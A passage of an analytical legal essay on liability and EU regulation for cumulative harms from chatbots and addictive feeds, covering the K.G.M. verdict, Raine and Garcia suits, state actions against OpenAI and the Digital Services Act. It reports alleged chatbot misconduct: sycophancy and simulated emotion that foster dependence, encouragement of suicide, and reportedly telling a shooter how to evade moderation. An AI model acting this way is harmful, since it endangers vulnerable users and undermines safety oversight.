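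A group might also have a convincing complaint even if none of its members does. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a language model on a million obscure books. Removing all of them might ruin the model, but removing one author's book would not change the model or the company's profits, so that author can't show that the company gained anything from using the book. The town's measles outbreak has the same structure.

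Claims are easier to combine when one assistant replaces thousands of separate advisers, because everyone who relied on it can raise the same question about its design. But personalization gives each user different answers, so the provider can argue that a court must examine every conversation separately. A claim about the policy behind the answers is therefore better suited to a class action than a claim about the answers themselves.

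The larger obstacle in the United States is that courts generally treat a class as a collection of individual claims. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed workers to use a statistical sample to prove their unpaid hours, partly because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual case. A 28% probability wouldn't be enough for any user to win alone, so users may not meet that condition. Judges have also been reluctant to adopt Rosenberg's approach on their own, so it would probably need legislation.

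Legislators could instead make the provider liable to everyone exposed to a forbidden design, without proof of further injury. Illinois's biometric data law works in roughly this way for companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. However, the sums can grow out of proportion to the harm. Paying just $10 to each of the invented assistant's 100 million users would cost $1 billion, or about $19,000 for each case the lean caused, and nearly all of it would go to people who had kept taking their medicine. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), class members could also recover damages in federal court only if they had suffered a concrete harm. And if users had accepted terms that required private arbitration and ruled out class actions, they might never get to present the evidence together.

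## Lawsuits over addictive feeds and chatbots

An American plaintiff has already won a case about harm from a pattern of use, though against social media companies rather than chatbot companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called K.G.M., after finding that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains that she blamed features that made it hard to stop watching, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than any one post or video.

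### Keeping content out of the case

American law made it hard for K.G.M. to sue over what she had watched, because it protects companies that carry other people's speech. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment protects free speech, including a publisher's choices about what to print. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, relied on both. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to content, so any harm came from the content.

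Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected these arguments and sent the case to trial. She held that a feature can be harmful in itself even if it works by drawing someone into harmful content. She also refused to compare endless scrolling to an editor's selection, because endless scrolling affects how people use a service whatever they are looking at. K.G.M. had testified that she chose Instagram because she liked the content. Kuhl replied that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might be relevant, but that there was also evidence that Instagram's features had affected her continued use.

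K.G.M. got her case to trial by separating design from content, but that separation also makes the verdict less useful to chatbot users. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, quotes the jury's instructions, under which a company was not liable for "recommending any third-party content" to her. The jury therefore could not hold Google liable for the way YouTube keeps choosing videos to suit the viewer, which is the part of YouTube that most resembles the invented assistant's lean.

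### What the jury decided

Jurors found on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realize it. They concluded that a reasonable company would have warned users, and that Meta's failure to do so was another substantial factor in the harm. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube. According to Good Morning America, ten of the twelve jurors agreed on every question, which is enough in a California civil case.

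None of the seven questions mentioned addiction. This made the jurors' task easier because, as the ABA Journal points out, social media addiction has no agreed definition. But the questions also didn't distinguish between features, so Meta can't tell from the answers whether removing infinite scroll would have been enough.

Half of the $6 million was compensation to K.G.M. for harms that included anxiety, depression and self-harm, and half was to punish the companies. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury's form required the two companies' shares to add up to 100%, and left no share for K.G.M.'s family circumstances or for TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of her suffering came from social media.

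Meta blamed K.G.M.'s troubles on other things, including her turbulent home life, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* notes that she had to prove only that it was a substantial factor. That is easier than proving it was the sole cause, but California's standard jury instruction requires a substantial factor to be more than remote or trivial, and usually adds that conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. If there is only a 28% chance that the invented assistant's lean made a user stop taking his medicine, he would probably lose. K.G.M. could also describe what autoplay had done to her, but a user who never noticed the lean couldn't testify about its effect.

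Calvert collects several objections to the verdict. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board pointed out that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which is a good reason to doubt causation in her case. The board also noted that most children who use social media have no severe problems. This objection is weaker, since most smokers never get lung cancer even though smoking causes it. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky objected that all media try to hold people's attention, as novels do with cliffhangers, which is a good argument against treating every engaging design as negligent. But the jury also found that the companies should have known their designs were dangerous to minors, and nobody has shown that cliffhangers pose a similar danger.

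In June 2026 Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes her conclusion that the jury had enough evidence to find Instagram's design features a substantial factor. In MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Meta called K.G.M.'s theory an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment and said it expected to win on appeal. Both companies appealed in July, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), and the appeal appears to be pending. If the appeals court decides that design and content can't be separated in this way, similar claims will become much harder to bring.

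### When a state sues

A state can sometimes avoid having to prove what harmed a particular person. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The state did not have to trace individual children's illnesses to Instagram. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), which implies 75,000 violations.

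Many other states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and unlawfully collecting young children's data. Their federal trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the deal for 29 states on the day they announced it. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts", according to Newsday.

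The agreement mostly regulates patterns of use, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalized. The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, which reduces the risk that teenagers will move to a rival. An independent auditor will monitor compliance. European regulators have objected to similar features at TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act.

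Because Meta settled, no court decided whether those features had harmed children across the country. By May 2026, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had also settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, which might have clarified how to prove harm to a whole population of pupils. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies, said the next school district's trial would begin in January 2027.

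### The first ruling on a chatbot

By early December 2026, no American court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for injuring anyone. The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had spent months in intense, sometimes sexual conversations with characters on Character.AI. In his last exchange, a character he loved had urged him to "come home" to her.

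The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. Like Judge Kuhl, she separated design from content, allowing product liability claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas its characters expressed.

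A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Judge Conway therefore decided that Garcia might have a case, not that Character.AI had contributed to her son's death. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury weighed the evidence, and no higher court reviewed what Judge Conway had said about speech.

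### Harmful answers and harmful patterns

OpenAI now faces the largest group of chatbot cases. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Adam was 16 when he killed himself that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to help write a suicide note, and that its memory, flattery and simulated sympathy had drawn him away from his family over several months.

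In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask for limits on developing AI that improves itself, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

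In the same week, private claimants filed five suits. One is a proposed class action about children's data, and the other four allege injuries from OpenAI's products. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the claimants, says that one of the four concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, and that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege harm to their mental health. The group expects the new cases to join a coordinated proceeding in California that includes many earlier cases.

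Some claimants object to a particular piece of advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. The alleged injury resembles the one in the invented example, but the alleged cause is a single schedule. A doctor could read it and say whether it was dangerous without knowing anything else about the woman's conversations.

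Other claimants rely more on what happened over time. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions. But he also alleges that it encouraged him to attempt suicide, which would be harmful in any conversation. The other prominent suits combine the two kinds of allegation in much the same way:

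| Suit | Particular answers alleged to be harmful | Pattern alleged to be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Sexual conversations with a child; a last message urging him to "come home" | Months of attachment to characters that seemed human |
| *Raine* | Discussion of suicide methods; an offer to help write a note | Memory, flattery and simulated sympathy that isolated him |
| Man with bipolar disorder | Encouragement to attempt suicide | Replies that deepened his delusions |
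| The eight states | Dangerous medical advice; help with planning violence | Agreeableness and imitated emotion that build trust and dependence |

Lawyers have good reasons to include both shocking messages and evidence about memory and engagement. A shocking message is easy for a jury to understand, while the other evidence helps explain why the user trusted the chatbot and why the company should have foreseen the danger. But a court could decide all of these cases for the claimants because of the harmful answers alone, without deciding whether the cumulative pattern was enough.

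### How OpenAI defends itself

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In its response to the suit, it said he had been at risk of suicide before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also accused him of breaking its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and argued that Section 230 barred the claims.

The Section 230 argument seems weak, because the law covers information that comes from somebody else and ChatGPT composes its own replies. OpenAI could respond that the user supplies the prompt and the model learned from other people's writing. The argument that Adam was already ill raises the same difficulty as K.G.M.'s home life. His illness may show that he would have died anyway, but a careful company would also expect an agreeable chatbot to harm vulnerable users like him.

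Both sides in *Raine* cite counts from the transcripts. The parents say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, but a referral to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals leaves out what ChatGPT said the rest of the time. A jury would learn more by reading the conversations in order and checking whether the referrals became rarer as the son got worse.

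A similar dispute concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. Victims and relatives are suing OpenAI for negligence and for aiding the attack. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and that employees had discussed calling the police but decided against it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it did not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a specific person. It made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and added that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

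In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. By citing these totals, OpenAI accepts that a court should consider the whole history, which is what a claimant alleging cumulative harm would want. The totals can also count against OpenAI, because someone who saw 1,800 refused requests together might have been much more alarmed than by any one of them. And the refusals don't excuse ChatGPT's other replies. IT之家 cites reporting by *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT told the shooter how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun.

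The claimants also allege that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. OpenAI replies that the shooter disliked the new version's cautious answers, announced a switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If true, this weakens the link between ChatGPT and the shooter's later actions, but not its link to the earlier months. It also illustrates a problem for any provider that makes its chatbot less pleasing to users, since those who most need a safer chatbot may leave first.

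OpenAI has answered the eight states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It told reporters that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A break reminder might help someone who talks to ChatGPT all night, but it would do little for someone who uses it ten minutes a day if it agrees with them too readily.

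### How a suit over the invented assistant would fare

A user who became dependent on the invented assistant could make much the same argument as K.G.M. Suppose the assistant ended every reply with a question, sent notifications when he stayed away, and never suggested a break. He could say that these features kept him talking until he lost touch with his friends, whatever the conversations were about. He would still have to prove causation, and an adult might get less sympathy than someone who had started as a child. But he wouldn't have to identify a harmful answer, and he could cite K.G.M.'s verdict if it survives the appeal.

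The user who stopped taking his medicine has a harder case, because his complaint is about what the answers said. Judge Kuhl's reasoning covers features that do harm regardless of content, but a chatbot's tendency to favor the user's opinions exists only in the content of its answers. He could call this tendency a design defect, since it comes from training and affects answers on every subject. The provider would reply that a court order to give more balanced answers would interfere with speech.

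The Supreme Court has not settled that question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that a platform can express itself by selecting other people's posts according to its own standards. But it expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and give them whatever they seem to want. A sycophantic chatbot arguably does the same. The user's argument would be especially strong if the provider had published rules telling the assistant not to flatter people, because the provider could hardly claim that the flattery was its message.

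A state might have the easiest case if the provider had advertised its assistant as impartial. The state could compare the advertisement with how often the assistant's answers took the user's side, and wouldn't need to prove that those answers had led anyone to stop taking a medicine. The nine states suing OpenAI could establish something similar about ChatGPT without a court deciding how much harm its agreeableness had caused. If the invented provider had never said anything about impartiality, a state would have to argue that the provider had hidden a risk it knew about, which would be difficult if it had never measured how often its assistant sided with users.

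## How the EU's Digital Services Act assigns responsibility for systemic risk

The Digital Services Act requires very large online services to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create for society. These risks can come from a service's design, how it functions or how people use it. "Very large" means having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Failing to look for these risks can itself break the law, so a provider that had never measured how often its assistant sided with users would be in a weaker position in the EU.

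The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has to prove that a service assessed a risk badly or did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that any video or answer was unlawful, or that the service made a particular person ill. Factory inspectors can similarly penalize the owner of an unguarded saw before anyone is hurt. According to a University of Luxembourg explainer, if an algorithm keeps pushing harmful material to minors, the legal issue includes the system that amplifies it, not just the individual video.

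Article 34 of the Act sorts systemic risks into four groups. The first covers illegal content, the second fundamental rights, and the third civic debate, elections and public security. The fourth covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". According to Recital 83, in the Act's explanatory preamble, risks in the fourth group may also come from "online interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions of recipients of the service".

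Serious dependence on a chatbot fits this wording fairly well. The Act doesn't mention belief drift, so a regulator would have to show what the drift could lead to. Drift that leads people to stop taking medicine they need is a public health problem, and drift in political beliefs might affect elections. Drift that only makes someone surer of their low opinion of a relative is probably not the Commission's business. The Act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so the Commission can act on a risk even if nobody has shown that it has hurt anyone.

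The 45 million threshold is based on the number of users, not the amount of harm. If 40 million of the invented assistant's users lived in the EU, the lean would make about 21,000 of them stop taking their medicine, but the provider would have none of these duties. In the rest of this discussion, the assistant has at least 45 million users in the EU.

### What a very large service has to do

Under Article 34, a company must assess its systemic risks at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender systems and other algorithms affect that risk. In 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards might be addictive, and TikTok made a binding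 commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The invented provider might similarly have to assess the effect of giving its assistant a memory before switching it on.

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. The company can choose which measures to take, and the Act lists options such as changing the design of the service and testing its algorithms. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, argues that effectiveness depends on outcomes. Measures for a video feed would have to reduce how often and for how long people get recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. A line under each of the assistant's answers warning that AI can make mistakes would be easy to add, but it would not be effective if people kept giving up the medicine at the same rate.

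Article 37 also requires the company to pay an independent organization to audit its compliance every year. The auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, although it can remove confidential information.

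Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how algorithms work. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's measures are adequate. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, and the company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A wider group of researchers can collect data that is already public on the service. Public data is useful for studying videos and posts, but a chatbot's conversations are mostly private. Someone studying the invented assistant would need internal data, such as counts of how often its answers sided with each user, or the results of the provider's own experiments.

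When the Commission suspects a breach, it first sends the company preliminary findings. The company can read the investigation file and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then accept binding promises from the company, drop the matter or decide that the company has broken the Act. If the breach was intentional or negligent, Article 74 lets the Commission fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine depends partly on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, but the Commission does not have to calculate it from the number of victims.

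### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists as evidence TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to the Commission's questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls.

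The Commission wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission appears not to have issued a final decision by early December.

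A careful company would want to know why thousands of children were using its app at night, even though night-time use is not the same as dependence. Article 34 is about whether the company took that kind of care. The same evidence would be much less help to a child suing over an illness. In its summary of the research, the Commission says only that features like these "may lead to compulsive behaviour".

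The Commission made much the same case against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July 2026, using the same kinds of evidence. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta had ignored information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could encourage compulsive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits Meta had switched on for them by default. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026), the finding imposed no penalty and gave Meta the chance to defend itself. This case also appears to have no final decision yet.

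Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) says the legal basis of the Meta finding is contestable and the finding is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Meta could argue, for instance, that Article 35 lets companies choose their own measures, so the Commission can't insist on removing infinite scroll. The Commission could reply that it offered such changes as examples and that Meta is free to propose others that work.

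The findings of 6 November 2026 come closest to an accusation of cumulative harm. They concern "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed, where people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that this repeated exposure can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were lawful and within TikTok's own rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. Each video looks harmless by itself, so a moderator checking them one at a time would have no reason to remove any.

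The investigators studied TikTok's internal records and about 20,000 videos, and consulted specialists in mental health and in the design of such systems. According to Martin, they concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is supposed to vary the feed, doesn't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" eventually stops helping. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want to see less of. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on people's stated preferences, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

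TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how its platform works. AsiaOne reports that TikTok could be fined in 2027 if it doesn't resolve the problem.

The evidence in this case is mostly about what TikTok shows people and is less direct about how the videos affect them. Audits of YouTube have also found that automated accounts can be shown different videos than real viewers are. The officials said they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but means outsiders can't tell how well they avoided this problem. TikTok, however, can check the investigation file for mistakes.

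However, the Commission only has to show that repeated exposure creates a foreseeable risk and that TikTok's measures don't reduce the exposure enough, not that the feed made anyone ill. TikTok has conceded much of the first point. As Isola describes, it accepts in its 2025 risk report that watching a lot of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even when every video follows the rules. The dispute is therefore likely to be about whether dispersing such videos reduces exposure enough.

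TikTok may already have good evidence about whether limiting repeated exposure to harmful subjects helps users. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent such repeated exposure. Comparing this group with everyone else could show whether the changes helped. But a control group like this can be hard to defend, because its members went without a protection that the company had already built.

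Chatbots would need a different remedy. A provider could stop training on thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4o and which are roughly equivalent to TikTok's viewing time. But relying more on stated preferences might make flattery worse. Someone watching a stream of weight-loss videos may well say she wants fewer of them, while someone whose chatbot agrees with him about his medicine may say he wants it to keep agreeing.

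### Whether ChatGPT's conversations are covered

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* describes this as the first time the Act's most demanding rules have applied to a generative AI service. The designation rests on OpenAI's own figure of about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Search Engine Journal points out that it is not a finding of wrongdoing by OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

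Before the designation, lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a written answer is one such format, so ChatGPT qualifies even though it doesn't return a list of links. The Commission agreed, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

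The remaining dispute is whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the narrow view that it covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question open. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. But Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as a system related to search. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment of search to require some examination of the underlying model.

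This matters for cumulative harm. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether his heart medicine is dangerous. If it searches the web, picks studies that support his fears and summarizes them, OpenAI has to assess the risk. If it gives the same answer from its training, OpenAI could ignore the risk under the narrow view. The user may not notice the difference, and the same training could have shaped both answers, so it would be strange to examine only one.

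The broad view is less convincing when a user asks whether a friend's silence means the friendship is over. Nobody would ordinarily call that a search, yet dependence probably develops more often in such conversations than in requests for facts. If the Commission wants OpenAI to assess these conversations, it would have a stronger legal basis if it designated the chat function separately, but it would first have to decide what kind of service the chat function is.

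Calling ChatGPT a search engine also leaves it outside some of the Act's other rules, such as Article 28. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that Article 28 requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security, and that the Commission's guidelines include turning off autoplay. But Stan points out that the platform label would also have given OpenAI a safe harbour, meaning protection from some kinds of liability.

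### An assessment of dependence and belief drift

The Act doesn't prescribe how to assess dependence or belief drift. Under Recital 90, companies should use the "best available information and scientific insights" and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. TikTok's report, as Isola describes it, is an example of what to avoid. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which includes repeated exposure, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk as Medium-High before its safety measures and Medium after them. TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and it gives little information about what users see after the first video on a subject.

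TikTok partly justified the lower rating by citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. As Isola puts it, the removal figures don't show whether a user still gets "a fifth video on the same theme". The report also measures TikTok's user tools by how many people adopt them, not by whether they help. A chatbot provider would make the same mistake if it cited the number of harmful answers it had blocked as evidence that its acceptable answers were safe.

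A better assessment would treat dependence and belief drift as separate risks and give an auditor something to check at each step:

| What the assessment should contain | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| A definition of each harm, such as being unable to cut down while losing touch with friends, or growing surer of a false belief and acting on it | Whether the company settled the definitions before it saw the results |
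| The number of EU users exposed, including minors and heavy users | Whether the company's records give the same totals |
| How often answers side with the user, and how this varies between users, over time, and with memory on or off | Whether test accounts show a similar pattern, and how often the company's detector is wrong |
| The effect on people, from a randomized comparison with an impartial version | Whether the trial was large and long enough, how many people dropped out, and whether the company reported every trial it ran |
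| The causes within the company's control, such as training signals, memory and notifications | Whether the pattern changes when engineers change one of them |
| How much each safety measure reduces the pattern and the harm | Whether the company measured results or only how many people used the measure |
| The result that would make the company withdraw an update | Whether it did so when that result occurred |

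The fourth row is the most demanding. If the invented assistant had exactly 45 million EU users, the lean would cause about 23,000 extra cases among them. Detecting that increase would take a trial with about 190,000 people, fewer than one in 200 of those users. No court has decided whether the Act requires such a trial, but a provider of that size could hardly claim to have too few users for one. For a risk with no warning signs, counting how often the assistant takes the user's side would be a more proportionate start.

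An auditor couldn't check everything in the table equally well. They could use test accounts and internal records to confirm how the assistant behaves, but it would be much harder to confirm that people are no worse off, especially if the company chose which outcomes to measure and stopped following people after a month.

### Vague standards, self-assessment and compensation

The Act lists systemic risks but doesn't define "systemic" or "addictive." A company may therefore not learn that it has broken the law until the Commission objects. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) supports the case against TikTok but complains that regulators have to prove a breach without first having set clear enough standards. She wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet.

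The Act's vagueness has some merit. Legislators finished it before ChatGPT existed, and a precise list of forbidden features would probably have left chatbots out. A rule against showing more than five sad videos in a row would also be easy to evade by inserting an unrelated video after the fifth. The preamble offers some guidance, such as considering how many people a risk could affect and whether the damage would be irreversible. By those criteria, 23,000 people giving up a necessary medicine looks systemic. A slight fall in millions of people's satisfaction with their friendships is much harder to classify, and a company could reasonably ask for more guidance before being fined for it.

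Regulating belief drift could also lead the regulator to judge opinions. It can check whether a medicine works, but an official who decided what counts as an impartial answer about immigration would have a great deal of power over political debate. The Act requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they assess risks and choose measures, and officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content. It would be safer to test whether the assistant's answer to the same question changes with the user's politics, because the Commission could do this without deciding which answer is right.

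Many people first object that companies assess themselves. Dittmer thinks relying on their reports puts regulators at a disadvantage, and TikTok's single rating shows how little a report can reveal. But an outside assessor would still need the company's cooperation, because the company has the data. Regulators can also use a report against the company that wrote it. Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, and the Commission then accused the company of failing to analyse them properly.

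Civil liability can discourage companies from testing for harm, but under Article 34, failing to test may itself be a breach. Companies still have an incentive to avoid testing, because if they find a serious risk, they have to pay to address it. A company might prefer a study too small to find anything, so the auditor needs to check the sample size.

Auditors have a conflict of interest, since the company chooses and pays them. They can also confirm that a company held meetings, wrote a policy and followed its procedures more easily than they can find out whether users are better off. The Act limits how long the same auditor can serve and forbids fees that depend on the result. The Commission's detailed rules also provide for tests of algorithms, so auditors don't have to take the company's word for how its algorithms behave. These rules help auditors check what an assistant says, but they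 help less with measuring its effect on people, because an auditor with a few months to cover the whole Act can't run a year-long trial. The most practical solution may be for auditors to review the design of a trial run by the company before it starts, and for vetted researchers to reanalyse the data afterwards.

Enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach preliminary findings. Such a delay matters more for chatbots than for lasting features like infinite scroll, because a chatbot may go through several new models in two years. When researchers repeated a test of GPT-5 after two months, its behaviour had changed dramatically. The Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases and can make a company's promises binding, as it did with TikTok Lite. *Searching for Answers* warns that the Commission is a political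 body as well as the enforcer, which exposes its cases to pressure from the United States. A chatbot company with political allies in Washington might hope for a slower investigation or a smaller fine.

A fine doesn't go to the people the service harmed, but Article 54 lets users seek compensation for damage a company caused by breaking the Act, and consumer organizations can bring claims for groups of them. National courts can't contradict a Commission decision, so a user could rely on one to show that the provider had failed to control the risk. He would still have to prove that this failure made him stop taking his medicine. If everyone's conviction shifted slightly, the chance that it did would be only about 28%, so he could lose his case even if the provider had already paid a large fine for the same lean.

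## Other rules that name dependence or accumulated harm

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties only on very large services, and it may not cover all of a chatbot's conversations. Several other rules mention dependence or accumulated harm, or address them in other terms. Some require a company to act after a certain number of hours, others when a user shows signs of trouble or when serious harm is likely.

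| Rule | Who has to act | What triggers the duty | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use an AI system | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | The pattern, if its effect is strong enough |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models who sign it | Having such a model to assess | A model's ability to manipulate people |
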